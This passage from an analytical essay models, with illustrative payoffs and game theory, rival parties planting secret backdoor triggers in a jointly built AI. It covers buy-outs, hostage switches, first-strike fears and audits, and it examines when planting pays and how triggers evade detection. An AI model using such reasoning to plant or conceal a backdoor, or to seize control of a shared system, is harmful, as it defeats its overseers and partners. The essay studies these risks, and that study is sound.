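Suppose the territory is worth 1, country 2 would win with probability 0.6 if strong and 0.3 if weak, and war costs each side 0.1. A strong country 2 expects 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from war, while a weak one expects 0.2. If country 1 thinks there is less than a 60% chance that country 2 is strong, its best offer is 0.2. A strong country 2 refuses, and they fight. A strong country 2 could instead let inspectors in and get an offer of 0.5, but country 1 would then attack the weak point, leaving country 2 worse off than if it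 had fought.

Conditional disclosure solves this. A strong country 2 admits the inspectors only if country 1 has committed to offering 0.6 and leaving the weak point alone. Country 2 then gets 0.6 instead of 0.5, and country 1 gets 0.4 instead of the 0.3 it would expect from war.

If country 2 could prove its strength without exposing the weak point, it wouldn't need country 1's commitment. A strong country would prove its strength, and country 1 would conclude that a silent one was weak. A trigger's holder usually can't prove that the trigger exists without exposing it, so silence doesn't indicate that there is no trigger. DiGiovanni and Clifton expect a similar problem for AIs that would have to share all the parameters of a neural network to prove one fact about themselves.

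### The assumptions a trigger breaks

The theorem requires verifiable disclosure. A holder with a suitable trigger can prove that the trigger exists, but if triggers are undetectable, a party without one can't prove that it has none, and a holder can't prove that it has disclosed all of its triggers. In the war example, inspectors can verify whether an army is weak or strong, but nobody can verify by inspection that a joint AI has no triggers.

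The theorem also requires devices that behave as the other players expect. In a merger, the obvious device is the joint AI, which could follow a rule that gives the holder a larger share after a successful demonstration. But if the AI has a trigger, its visible rules may not determine what it does. The theorem's devices check whether another player has submitted the agreed device, and a version with an undetectable trigger would pass that check.

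DiGiovanni and Clifton also construct a version with computer programs that simulate each other. Each program normally cooperates only if the other does, but with a small probability it cooperates anyway, so the simulations don't go on forever. The programs must not be able to detect whether they are in a simulation, because one that could detect this could cooperate in the simulation and defect in the real game. A trigger gives its holder a similar opportunity, since the partner's tests won't contain the secret input.

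The parties could enforce the deal outside the joint AI instead. Companies could write a contract, although a court might refuse to enforce a payment for sabotage. States could leave a deposit with a third party, if they could find one that both trusted. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2026) retells a story about the poet Goethe, who left a secret minimum price for one of his works with his lawyer. The lawyer leaked it to the publisher, who could then offer exactly that much.

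Canetti and colleagues show how to do without the lawyer. Someone who sets a rule, such as a seller with a secret price, can send a message that commits them to the rule without revealing it. They can then prove that the rule has certain properties and that each result follows from it. The method uses zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true while revealing almost nothing else. A partner could use it to commit to a payment rule without revealing its other secrets, which partly answers the objection about the neutral arbiter.

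However, the method only makes a breach visible, and somebody still has to punish it. That may be enough to make the partner hand over the larger share it promised. It is much less useful against a holder who promises not to activate the trigger, because the breach might become visible only once the holder controls the joint AI.

### The price of a buy-out

Suppose these problems have been solved. In the illustrative payoffs for the joint AI, if *a*, the probability that activation succeeds, is 0.9, using the trigger is worth 82 to the holder and leaves the partner with 5. Together they get 87, which is 13 less than the honest total of 100. A buy-out would save those 13 points, and splitting them evenly would give the holder 88.5 and the partner 11.5.

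For any *a* above 0.5, where the holder would otherwise use the trigger, the same calculation gives the holder

(10 + 80a) + (40 − 30a) / 2 = 30 + 65a

and the partner 70 − 65a.

| Chance of success, *a* (illustrative) | Holder, trigger used | Partner, trigger used | Holder, buy-out | Partner, buy-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 58 | 20 | 69 | 31 |
| 0.7 | 66 | 15 | 75.5 | 24.5 |
| 0.8 | 74 | 10 | 82 | 18 |
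| 0.9 | 82 | 5 | 88.5 | 11.5 |
| 1 | 90 | 0 | 95 | 5 |

The partner has to commit to the buy-out before it sees the trigger, because it will be tempted to break its promise afterwards. If the trigger has only an even chance of surviving disclosure, a partner that is free to respond can expect to negotiate a share of 27.5, as in the earlier calculation for threats, compared with 11.5 under the buy-out. A holder who foresees this will keep the trigger secret unless the partner's promise is binding.

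A buy-out also makes it safer to join the merger. Suppose a party has no trigger and believes the other side has one with probability *q*. Without a buy-out, it expects 50(1 − q) + 5q from merging, which beats the 30 from separate development if *q* is below about 0.44. With a buy-out, it expects 50(1 − q) + 11.5q, so merging is better if *q* is below about 0.52.

### Planting a trigger to sell it

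This gain may not last, because the buy-out also gives parties more reason to plant a trigger. At *a* = 0.9, a party that plants a trigger expects 32 points more than its honest share if it uses the trigger, and gets 38.5 more if it can sell it instead. A party that values the effort, risk and reputational harm of planting at 35 points would have stayed honest without the buy-out, but now has a reason to plant.

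The effect is stronger for mediocre triggers. At *a* = 0.6, the gain from planting rises from 8 points to 19, because using an unreliable trigger wastes more, so a buy-out saves more. A sale also suits cautious parties. The party in the earlier example, which values each payoff at its square root, would not use a trigger with a 60% chance of success but would accept a guaranteed 69 points for it. It could also sell the trigger quickly, before the partner had much time to find it.

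The buy-out hurts the partner overall if it encourages too much planting. The partner loses 45 points if the holder uses a trigger and 38.5 if the holder sells it, so the buy-out helps the partner only if it makes a trigger less than about 17% more likely. For example, if *q* would be 0.3 without a buy-out, the partner is worse off if the buy-out raises *q* above 0.35.

This problem doesn't arise in DiGiovanni and Clifton's model because chance determines whether Country 2 has a strong army. Country 2 doesn't build one in order to be rewarded for revealing it. A participant in the LessWrong exchange raised a similar problem with an imagined AI that only wants to make paperclips. If a rival will make concessions to avoid a destructive war, the paperclip maker has a reason to invest in weapons until war would be destructive enough to win those concessions. The defender of settlement replied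 that the AIs would account for a possible arms race when bargaining, so they would never have to run it. By that reasoning, two equal rivals who could each plant a trigger would keep the even split without planting one, but only if each can tell that the other hasn't.

Capping the payment can limit the incentive to plant a trigger. If the cap keeps the holder's total at 82 when *a* is 0.9, selling the trigger is worth no more than using it. The partner keeps all 13 points saved and ends up with 18, so it could merge at any *q* up to about 0.63. Planting still beats honesty by 32 points, the same margin as without a buy-out.

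The right cap is hard to set because it depends on *a*. Using a trigger with *a* = 0.6 is worth only 58, so a larger share that brought its holder's total to 82 would quadruple the gain from planting it, from 8 points to 32. The partner would have to find out how good the trigger was, but a demonstration on an isolated copy wouldn't settle that, and the holder would have a strong incentive to exaggerate.

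The parties could instead offer an amnesty before construction, or at least before they hand over their assets. Anyone who admits to tampering with the data, components or early versions of the AI would keep the honest share, with no penalty or reward. The amnesty would give parties little encouragement to plant triggers, but it wouldn't attract a holder with a good trigger, who would be giving up 82 to get 50.

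An amnesty would mainly attract holders with poor triggers. Suppose *a* is 0.4 and there is a 40% chance that the partner will eventually find the trigger and punish the holder. The holder then expects 34 if it leaves the trigger unused and 42 if it uses it, so it would use it. With an amnesty, it would confess and keep 50, and the partner would expect 50 instead of 30. An amnesty would also help leaders who discover that one of their employees has planted a trigger, since they could report it without ruining the merger.

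Another possibility is to refuse to give anything in return for a trigger and fix the shares in advance. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* gives the example of the United States and China agreeing on a fixed division of future resources while neither knows which of them would otherwise gain a decisive advantage. They would install automated systems to monitor and enforce the deal. Fixed shares would remove the reward for giving up a trigger, but not for using one. A partner facing a real trigger would also be tempted to make an exception, because 11.5 points are better than 5. The automated enforcement system would be a good place to hide a trigger, too.

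All these schemes assume that each side acts as a single party. Another comment in the LessWrong exchange pointed out that Fearon makes the same assumption about states, although leaders who get most of a war's benefits and suffer little of its harm may start one that is bad for their country. Similarly, if only one employee secretly holds the trigger, paying the company more does little to persuade that employee to give it up. The partner could pay the employee directly, but then any employee who could plant a trigger would have a reason to plant one and sell it.

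### The second trigger

A holder who sells its only trigger can't prove that it had no others. Any feasible test that could certify the repaired AI as clean would also distinguish it from an AI with a second trigger, which is impossible if that trigger is undetectable. Records of how the parties trained the AI might provide some reassurance, but only if they are complete and the holder couldn't alter them.

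In the illustrative payoffs, a large payment offers some protection. A holder who has sold a trigger for a total of 88.5 can gain at most 1.5 points by seizing control with a second trigger, so the attempt is worthwhile only if its probability of success is above 0.98. This protection would weaken if the joint AI became much more valuable while the payment stayed the same.

The smaller the share the holder accepts for giving up one trigger, the more it can gain by using another that it kept secret. Suppose it has two triggers, with success probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9. It shows the partner the worse one and agrees to give it up for a total share of 69. It can then expect 82 from using the better one, so it does. The partner has given up 19 points of its honest share to remove a trigger the holder didn't need, and has a 90% chance of losing the rest. A partner offered a mediocre trigger therefore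 has good reason to wonder whether the holder has kept a better one.

Handing over the trigger is also difficult, because once the holder reveals the secret input or key, the partner may be able to use it until somebody repairs the AI. If the two sides couldn't remove the trigger together, they could build a new AI from scratch. At *a* = 0.9, this is worthwhile only if it uses up less than the 13 points that the buy-out saves. Rebuilding would also give each side another chance to plant a trigger.

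## Triggers held by both sides as hostages

A side that sells one trigger can't prove that it has no others, so buy-outs may never rid a joint AI of triggers. The rivals could instead accept that each side has one. If each can wreck the joint AI, each might keep the agreement for fear that the other would use its trigger. The triggers would then work as hostages. A hostage is something that one side values and knowingly puts under the other side's control to guarantee a promise.

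### From royal children to nuclear missiles

Ancient rulers handed over prominent people as hostages to guarantee that they would release prisoners or leave a territory. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) thought that modern states could learn from such customs, because enemies who don't trust each other and have no court to appeal to still need agreements that work. Ancient enemies also drank from the same glass to show that the wine was safe, met in public so that neither could massacre the other, and exchanged spies so that each side had a source it could believe. *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* (Schelling, 1993) adds marriages between the enemies' children to the list.

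One of his examples is a kidnapper who would like to free his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will go to the police. The prisoner would promise silence, but the kidnapper has no reason to believe him. The prisoner could win his release by confessing to something that exposes him to blackmail, or by committing such an act in front of the kidnapper, because the kidnapper could then hurt him if he talked.

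Giving a hostage without getting one in return is risky. Schelling mentions John Collier's story "Wet Saturday", in which a man overhears a murder and is forced at gunpoint to leave his own fingerprints at the scene so that he won't dare report it. The murderer then cheats him, and Schelling remarks that the man should have insisted on evidence that incriminated both of them.

Schelling saw mutual nuclear vulnerability as an exchange of hostages on the largest possible scale. Each superpower could destroy the other's population with missiles, so neither had to send hostages abroad. But the comparison works only if each side could still strike back after a surprise attack. Otherwise, the superpowers would be like two gunmen in the Old West who could each kill the other, but who both had a reason to draw first because the one who did might walk away unharmed.

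The main drawback of hostages is that the taker can't tell how much the giver values them. A king who sends his daughter to an enemy's court may be unable to convince the enemy that he cares about her. In a merger, one party might give its partner a switch that shuts down the joint AI while secretly keeping a working copy elsewhere.

### Why a hostage should be worth little to its taker

In *Credible Commitments*, Williamson (1983) distinguishes commitments, which are reciprocal acts that protect a relationship, from threats, which are one-sided attempts to gain an advantage. A secret trigger is clearly a threat. Two openly exchanged switches could be commitments, depending on what each side gains by using its switch.

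Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, explains why that gain matters. A supplier invests in equipment useful mainly for one buyer's orders. The buyer can get a better price by posting a hostage, such as a sum of money that the supplier keeps if the buyer cancels. But a supplier who wants to keep the money may provoke the cancellation or exploit a technicality, and will often find something to argue about because no contract covers everything that might happen. Williamson therefore advises a king who loves two daughters equally to offer the ugly one. Losing her would hurt him just as much, but the other side would be less tempted to keep her.

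The illustrative payoffs show the same temptation. Suppose the merger agreement allows a party to use its trigger if it catches its partner cheating. If the trigger seizes control, a party gets 90 by making an accusation and 50 by leaving the honest joint AI alone, so it gains by inventing a breach. If the trigger only disables the AI, both sides return to separate development and each get 30, so a false accusation leaves the accuser 20 worse off.

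### What experiments have found

*Hostages as a Commitment Device* (Raub and Keren, 1993) models cooperation through hostages and tests the model's predictions in several experiments. Its companion paper, *Resolving social conflicts through hostage posting* (Keren and Raub, 1993), applies the idea to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both do better if neither cheats than if both do.

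A merger can have this structure even if nobody plans a takeover. Suppose each party can cheat by secretly diverting the joint AI's computing time to its own projects. If both stay honest, each gets 50 points. If only one cheats, it gets 65 and its partner gets 25. If both cheat, each gets 30. Now suppose each party posts a hostage that it values at 20 points and loses if it cheats. Cheating an honest partner now yields 45, less than the 50 from staying honest. Against a partner who cheats, cheating yields 10, less than the 25 from staying honest. The hostage has to be worth more than 15 points, the gain from cheating an honest partner.

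Raub and Keren's results supported two ideas about how people decide. One is subgame perfection, in which players look ahead and count only on threats and promises that would still make sense to carry out later. The other is maximin, in which players choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Without hostages, a maximin player in the merger example cheats, because the worst outcome is 30 if it cheats and 25 if it is honest. A hostage worth just over 5 is enough to make honesty the safer choice. It's unclear how far such results apply to companies or states, whose decisions involve many people and whose hostage might be a system they depend on.

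A later survey, Raub's *Commitments by Hostage Posting* (2009), complicates Williamson's advice. It reports that in much of the experimental work, including the 1993 study, hostages strongly increased trust and cooperation when the taker received some compensation. People seem to want compensation as well as the knowledge that a cheat will suffer. This is compatible with Williamson's advice if the compensation is small enough. In the example, a cheater could also pay its partner up to 20 points after the partner disables the AI. The partner would then get no more than the 50 it had from the honest arrangement, so it would have no reason to invent a breach, but a larger payment would give it one.

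Giving a hostage may also show that a party is reliable, but Raub finds that this works only if unreliable parties lose more by giving one. His example is an employee who moves house to be near a new job. The move hurts an employee more if they expect another offer, because it weakens their position with the other employer. By contrast, a party that plans to seize the joint AI loses little by giving its partner an off switch that it expects to disable first, and its offer would look just as generous as an honest one.

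### Which triggers could serve as hostages

These arguments suggest several conditions for a hostage. Both sides must know about it, and the giver must hand it over willingly. Using it should hurt the giver without enriching the taker. The taker must still be able to use it after a betrayal. It should not go off by accident, and a thief should not be able to set it off.

Two secret triggers don't work as hostages, because neither side can be deterred by a trigger it doesn't know about. If the rivals later discover each other's triggers, they could leave both in place, much as nuclear powers live with weapons that their rivals never agreed to. That might deter cheating, but the triggers would also be evidence of bad faith, and each side would have to wonder what else the other had hidden.

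Disclosure doesn't remove the incentive to use a trigger that seizes control, since using it is still worth 90. A trigger that only disables the AI works better, because once both sides know about it, it is in effect an agreed kill switch. Schelling makes a similar distinction between weapons. A missile that can destroy the other side's missiles gives its owner a reason to fire first, while the owner of a missile that can hurt only people gains nothing from surprise, and Schelling calls this second kind of weapon "profoundly defensive".

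The switch must also survive a betrayal. A party seizing the joint AI would probably begin by blocking its partner's switch, so the switch can't depend on the AI or on machines that the AI runs. Routine updates might also break a switch built into the network. But the parties can openly test an agreed switch on a copy of the AI after each update, which the holder of a secret trigger can't safely do.

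Raub shows that an honest party will refuse to post too valuable a hostage if it could lose it through bad luck. In the illustrative payoffs, merging gains each side 20 points. If a party had a one-in-four chance of losing an additional hostage by accident, it should refuse to post one worth more than 80 points to it. A state that had let the joint AI run its power grid might lose far more than that in a sudden shutdown. Theft is also a danger, since non-replicability would stop somebody who saw a test from copying the trigger but not an employee from stealing the key.

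The parties could reduce these risks by dividing control as well as exchanging hostages. Schelling mentions partners who tear a treasure map in half, or who give one the gun and the other the ammunition. A joint AI might similarly need approval from both sides before taking a major action, while either side alone could stop it.

### How a disabling switch deters cheating

Suppose each side has a switch that permanently disables the joint AI, and one side considers diverting computing time. Successful cheating pays 65. If the partner detects it and disables the AI, the cheater gets 30. Let p be the probability of detection. Honesty is better if

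65(1 − p) + 30p < 50

so p must exceed 15/35, or about 0.43. The switch makes a large difference here. If the only consequence of detection were that the cheater had to return what it took, it would end up with 50 when caught and 65 when not. It would gain by cheating at any p below 1.

The partner's threat to use the switch is believable only if using it would be in the partner's interest at the time. One online summary of Williamson's article argues that hostages add nothing to the analysis because the taker will harm a hostage only under this condition. That conclusion is too strong, since handing over a hostage can change what is in the taker's interest. In the example, a partner that expects the cheating to continue would get 25 by tolerating it and 30 by disabling the AI, so its threat is believable. If the cheating wasted nothing and left the partner with 35, the partner would lose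 5 points by disabling the AI. The threat would also be weaker if the cheater had already stopped, because the partner could then keep an honest AI.

Smaller punishments may be easier to believe. Schelling suggests dividing a threat into steps when the offence comes in steps, so that each breach brings a modest penalty. The partner might suspend part of the joint AI for a month instead of disabling all of it forever. However, a smaller penalty requires better detection to deter cheating. If punishment reduced the cheater's payoff from 65 to 45, cheating would be worthwhile unless p exceeded 0.75.

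Schelling also considered whether a secure balance might encourage smaller conflicts, since neither side would expect them to lead to total war. He replied that limited retaliation would become more credible for the same reason. Two rivals with secure off switches would face the same trade-off. Neither would destroy the whole AI over a little stolen computing time, but each could risk a measured response.

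False alarms weaken deterrence because they punish honesty. If an honest party has a probability f of losing the joint AI to a false accusation, its expected payoff falls to 50 − 20f. The detection rate then has to satisfy

p > (15 + 20f) / 35

If f is 0.2, p must exceed about 0.54. More sensitive detection therefore helps only if it catches more cheating without producing too many false alarms.

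An equal exchange of switches can also become unequal over time. At first, each side would get 30 points if it returned to separate development, so threatening to disable the AI gives neither an advantage. Suppose one side then keeps its research team and would get 40 after a shutdown, while the other lets its team go and would get only 10. Under the Nash solution, the first side could use the threat to demand 65 of the 100 points. The rivals might therefore agree on how much independent capacity each must maintain, even though paying for it reduces what they save by merging.

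### Two secret triggers

The situation is more dangerous if both rivals have secretly planted triggers that seize control. Let k be the probability that activating first disables the other side's trigger. If this works, the first to strike gets 90. If it doesn't, the other side retaliates and both get 0. Assume that nothing else can go wrong with either trigger. Striking a partner who would otherwise hold back pays if

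90k > 50

so k must exceed about 0.56.

Secrecy makes this worse. At k = 0.5, a first strike is worth 45 on average, less than the honest share of 50, so two holders who knew about each other would both hold back. But a party that believes it has the only trigger expects 90 and strikes. Secrecy could therefore lead two holders into a fight that both would otherwise have avoided. Neither can easily warn the other, because the rival would then know what to disable.

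Even a holder who would rather keep the peace may strike if it fears being struck. Let s be the probability it assigns to the other side activating now, and suppose that each side gets 20 if both strike at once. A side that holds back gets 50 if the other does too, and 0 if the other strikes. Striking is therefore better if

90k(1 − s) + 20s > 50(1 − s)

At k = 0.5, this simplifies to 25s > 5, so s must exceed 0.2.

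| First-strike advantage, *k* (illustrative) | Value of striking if the other side holds back | Strike if *s* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 0.67 |
| 0.3 | 27 | 0.53 |
| 0.4 | 36 | 0.41 |
| 0.5 | 45 | 0.20 |
| 0.55 | 49.5 | 0.02 |
| 0.6 | 54 | Any value |

Fear matters little when a first strike is unlikely to disable the other trigger, but a small increase in k near the middle of the table makes a large difference. The outcome of simultaneous strikes is also crucial, because a holder strikes out of fear only when striking can save something. If that outcome were 0 for both sides instead of 20, fear would never justify a strike at k = 0.5. A party that expected an attack would lose everything whether it struck or not, and if no attack came, it would do better by having waited.

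### How fear feeds on itself

Schelling illustrates the problem with a man who takes a gun downstairs to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may shoot because he thinks the man is about to, and the man may shoot because he thinks the burglar expects him to. Schelling says partners who could each run off with their shared money face the same problem.

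Schelling found that successive rounds of such thoughts don't gradually raise the chance of an attack if the players are calculating and well informed. He gave each player a known probability of attacking when it shouldn't, for instance by mistake, and worked out what the other would do. Either both players choose to hold back, leaving only the original risk of a mistake, or both choose to attack.

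In the example with k = 0.5, suppose both sides know that each has a 15% chance of striking by mistake. That is below 0.2, so both hold back and the chance stays at 15%. Now suppose that one side's chance is 25% and the other's is zero. The reliable side strikes to protect itself, and the unreliable side, expecting this, strikes too. The reliable side would have held back against an equally reliable one.

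In a long relationship, even small risks can add up to make striking better than waiting. Schelling also analysed a version in which the players take turns, so whoever attacks is sure to be first. In the illustrative case, striking becomes better than waiting once the total chance of a later mistaken strike exceeds 10%. If the other side has a 3% chance of a mistake on each of its turns, four remaining turns are enough. This assumes that the parties collect their 50 points only at the end. They would have more reason to wait if the joint AI benefited them along the way.

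A gradual spiral develops if people react from nerves instead of calculation. Each side becomes more likely to strike as the other looks more nervous, and each notices the change in the other. Suppose each side's chance of striking is 5% plus a fraction of the other's chance. If the fraction is 0.6, both chances settle at 12.5%. If it is 0.8, they settle at 25%, and a calculating holder who faced that risk at k = 0.5 would strike. Schelling adds that a group can behave this way even if its members are calm. The members of a company's board might each vote to strike at a different level of danger, so every rise in danger makes a majority more likely.

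Warning systems can create the same spiral even when neither side is nervous. A side that makes its alarm more sensitive will miss fewer attacks but have more false alarms, any of which could cause it to attack. Its rival sees the added danger and makes its own alarm more sensitive too. Both end up less safe than if they had agreed to limit their alarms' sensitivity. In some versions of Schelling's model, two similar rivals would do best with no warning systems. But such an agreement would be hard to enforce, because an alarm's sensitivity depends partly on how long people are willing to wait for confirmation in an emergency.

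Schelling also allows for exceptions. If one side's better alarm makes it much harder to surprise, the other side has less to gain by attacking and may relax its own alarm. The wargame by Schneider and colleagues gives only limited support to the idea that vulnerability makes people attack. In the severe crisis, teams with a secret exploit used it only slightly more often if they also knew of a vulnerability of their own.

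### Accidental activation

Two triggers can go off by accident even if neither side decides to strike. If each independently has a 2% chance per year of firing by mistake, the chance that at least one fires within ten years is about one in three. An accident with a disabling switch would lower each side's illustrative payoff by 20 points. An accident with a trigger that seizes control could ruin the partner or provoke retaliation against a party that never meant to fire it.

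The joint AI might also only appear to have changed sides. Schelling quotes the Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko's warning that meteors and electronic interference could show up on radar. If the United States and the Soviet Union sent bombers towards each other after such a false alarm, each would see the other's planes and conclude that the attack was real. Similarly, an unexplained fault in a joint AI could lead one party to prepare its trigger, and the other might take this as proof of an attack.

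Somebody else could cause the confusion deliberately. Schelling cites Arthur Lee Burns, who studied how a third party might provoke a war between two others with an act that either of them could have committed. An employee or an outside competitor who knew about one of the triggers could use it and let the two rivals blame each other.

In such a crisis, an innocent party needs to prove its innocence quickly. Schelling points out that an inspection system designed to catch the guilty may not be good at this. Catching cheats usually means looking for suspicious evidence over a long time, but an innocent party needs positive evidence of what it is doing at that moment. He recommends building more inspection capacity than the parties normally need, because they won't have time to add it during a crisis.

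The parties to a joint AI could keep the keys to both off switches under seals that each side can check at any time. An unbroken seal would be good evidence that nobody had used the key. The holder of a secret trigger can't offer similar evidence without first admitting that the trigger exists.

### Reducing the advantage of striking first

Schelling argues that a party should sometimes weaken its own ability to attack and strengthen its rival's defences. If neither side can gain from a surprise attack, neither has to worry that the other will strike out of fear. He compares this to two distrustful partners who each put a padlock on their shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him, because otherwise they can't do business together. In a merger, the richer party might pay for its partner's independent off switch for the same reason.

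Having more triggers can also make a first strike less attractive. Schelling showed this with an example in which each missile has an even chance of destroying an enemy missile. An attacker that wants to leave the enemy with fewer than 100 missiles needs just over 200 of its own if the enemy starts with 200, but more than 2,400 if the enemy starts with 800. Suppose a first strike has a 70% chance of disabling any one trigger in the joint AI. Striking a single trigger is worthwhile because 70% exceeds the 56% chance of success that a striker needs. If there are two independent triggers, the chance of disabling both is only 49%, so striking is no longer worthwhile.

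Triggers inside the same AI are unlikely to be independent, since one round of retraining could remove them all. Off switches in separate places would be harder to disable together. Adding triggers also makes an accident more likely. If each trigger has a 2% chance of misfiring per year, going from two triggers to four raises the chance of at least one misfire in ten years from about 33% to 55%.

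The parties could also agree to pause the joint AI when either side becomes alarmed. A pause would give them time to investigate, but they couldn't keep it up forever. Schelling noticed the same problem with bombers, which are safe in the air only until they run out of fuel, so an attacker might wait for them to land. Both parties would lose the AI's work each day of a pause, so they should agree beforehand on what evidence would allow them to restart the AI.

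The safest change would be for both sides to replace triggers that seize control with switches that only disable the AI. Each could show the other its new switch and let the other test it. But if the old triggers were undetectable, neither could show that it had removed them.

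## How suspicion of a trigger stops a merger

If neither rival can show that it won't plant a secret trigger in the joint AI, each may decide that building alone is safer. Both then lose the gains from merging, even if neither would have planted one.

### How much doubt an honest party can accept

Suppose a party has no trigger and assigns a probability *q* to its partner holding one. Assume for now that a trigger always succeeds. In the illustrative payoffs, merging gives the honest party 50 if its partner is also honest and 0 if it isn't, while separate development gives it 30 for certain. Merging is better on average if

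50(1 − q) + 0 × q > 30

so *q* must be below 0.4. More generally, the highest suspicion at which an honest party still merges is

(joint payoff − separate payoff) / (joint payoff − payoff if betrayed)

If a state would gain little from merging, even a slight suspicion of a trigger can stop it. When separate development is worth 45, the limit on the probability of a trigger that the state can accept falls to 5/50, or 0.1. Rivals could easily be in this position if they could get most of the benefit from a looser agreement, such as one to build the separate but compatible systems that the Center on Long-Term Risk considered. The limit also falls if betrayal would be worse. For a state that rates the loss of its independence at −150 instead of 0, the limit is 0.1 even if separate development is worth only 30. The limit rises if the trigger is less reliable.

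A rival's eagerness to merge can add to the suspicion. Someone who plans to seize the joint AI always wants to build it, while honest parties sometimes refuse. Suppose a party starts with a *q* of 0.3 and thinks that half of all honest rivals would turn the merger down. If its rival accepts, *q* rises to

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) ≈ 0.46

which is above the limit. The more often honest parties refuse, the worse it looks when someone agrees. Used-car markets have a similar problem, because the owners of bad cars are the keenest to sell.

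### What a clean audit is worth

Suppose *q* is 0.5 and the parties run a test that finds 60% of triggers and wrongly flags 5% of clean systems. The chance that the AI has a trigger and passes is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The chance that it is clean and passes is 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475. After a clean result, suspicion is therefore

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.475) ≈ 0.30

This level of suspicion is low enough for a merger if separate development is worth 30, but not if it is worth 45. An alarm would raise suspicion to 0.92 and end the talks.

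| Share of triggers the test finds (illustrative) | Suspicion after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.10 |
| 60% | 0.30 |
| 17% | 0.47 |
| Trigger is undetectable | 0.50 |

The best rate that Lamerton and Roger's auditors achieved was 17%. A test that good would leave an honest party above the limit of 0.4. If the trigger is undetectable, neither a clean result nor an alarm should change anyone's mind about whether there is one.

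The mere possibility of an undetectable trigger can undermine an audit. Suppose a party thinks that half of all triggers are undetectable and that the test finds 60% of the others. A clean result then lowers its suspicion from 0.5 to about 0.42, which is still slightly too high for the merger to go ahead. Neither side knows what methods the other has, so a party that knows undetectable triggers are possible may be less reassured by an audit than one that doesn't.

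If repeated tests gave independent results, a second clean result would lower suspicion from 0.30 to 0.15. But a trigger that gets past one test will probably get past similar ones.

### The unravelling argument

One line of reasoning concludes that suspicion should prevent every merger. It has five premises:

- Both parties are able to plant a trigger.
- Planting one is cheap.
- Nobody will discover the trigger before its holder uses it.
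- Using it pays more than keeping the agreement.
- Each party seeks the highest payoff for itself and knows that the other does too.

If all five are true, each party plants a trigger and expects the other to do the same, so *q* is 1. An honest party would refuse to merge. Planting its own trigger wouldn't help if both sides then rushed to strike first. Each would get 20 in the earlier example, less than the 30 from separate development, so neither would merge.

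A rival may not be able to plant a trigger. A party that thinks there is only a 30% chance that its rival can do so can't rationally have a *q* above 0.3, so it can merge. The published theorems don't provide an undetectable trigger for a large language model trained in the usual way. But an intelligence service might know unpublished methods, and its rival has no good way to estimate the chance of that.

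The cost of planting the trigger is probably a weak obstacle. At *a* = 0.9, using the trigger is worth 82, so only a cost above 32 points would deter its holder. A party that expects to gain control of a very powerful AI would hardly count the expense of specialists and secrecy as that large.

The chance of discovery matters much more. Let *d* be the probability that the partner finds the trigger before its holder uses it, which leaves the holder with the same 10 points as a failed activation. Planting then pays only if

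82(1 − d) + 10d > 50

so a *d* above about 0.44 makes it unprofitable. At *a* = 0.6, a chance of discovery of only 17% is enough. Discovery need not come from a test. If six people know the secret and each independently has a 10% chance of revealing it, the total chance is already 47%.

A test that finds 60% of triggers would therefore deter a calculating party from planting one, provided that party knew in advance that the test would be run. The partner would have to run the test at least 74% of the time to keep the overall chance of discovery above 44%. Once the partner believed that nobody was planting triggers, it might skip the test to save the expense, so the agreement should make the test compulsory.

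Using a trigger may also be less worthwhile than the argument assumes. Parties that are cautious, or whose aims can be fully satisfied, need better odds before using one, although the prospect of a buy-out could make planting a trigger attractive even to them. And if striking first is unlikely to disable the other side's trigger, two parties that each have one could both hold back, and the merger would survive.

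A few ruthless parties may be enough to stop a merger, even though many companies and governments keep their promises when breaking them would pay. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) studies two players who would almost certainly both prefer that neither acquired new weapons, although each wants weapons if it thinks the other will get them. There is a small chance that a player prefers to arm whatever the other does, and under some conditions this makes an arms race certain. The most nervous players arm because they might be facing a committed armer, slightly calmer ones arm because of the nervous ones, and so on until everyone arms. Parties to a merger who wanted triggers only for self-defence could all end up adding them for the same reason.

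Talking can stop this process. Baliga and Sjöström show that if players who would arm no matter what are rare enough, exchanging non-binding messages that don't directly affect payoffs can bring the chance of an arms race close to zero. In a merger, talking works only if both sides believe that very few rivals would plant a trigger no matter what.

### Preventive war against states that are not arming

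The unravelling argument assumes that nobody will discover a trigger, but an inspector who sometimes finds one may not solve the problem for either side. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) analyses this problem for states that might be secretly arming.

In their basic model, two states divide something worth 1 in each of two periods. The weaker state can spend C in the first period on weapons that arrive in the second. The stronger state sees an investment with probability p, and sees nothing if none was made. It then offers a division or starts a preventive war, which would stop any weapons from arriving. Let E be the effect of the weapons on what the weaker state could demand in the second period, and W the amount a war would destroy.

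Peace prevails if E is smaller than C, because the weapons aren't worth buying. It also prevails if E is smaller than W, because the stronger state would rather live with the weapons than fight. In all other cases, peace depends on whether the stronger state is likely enough to notice the investment. The weaker state won't arm if

(1 − p)E ≤ C

If p is 1, the threat of war always deters an investment that would be worth fighting a war to prevent. Kocher, in *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, considers this significant because scholars had long blamed preventive wars on rising states' inability to promise restraint. If everyone can see a state arming, its rival can threaten war early enough to stop the rise, and no promise is needed.

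If all three conditions fail, neither side can follow a fixed plan. If the weaker state never armed, the stronger one would trust it, and arming would pay. If it always armed, the stronger one would always attack, and arming would be a waste. So each side has to be unpredictable. Debs and Monteiro derive the probability that the weaker state arms,

1 / [p + (1 − p)E/W]

and the probability that the stronger state keeps the peace after seeing nothing,

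C / [(1 − p)E]

The table uses invented values of 0.4 for E, 0.2 for W and 0.1 for C. A mistaken war is one against a state that was not arming.

| Chance of seeing the investment, p (illustrative) | Chance of arming | Chance of war | Share of wars that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 57% | 71% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 67% | 25% |
| 0.7 | 77% | 62% | 6% |
| 0.75 or more | 0% | 0% | None |

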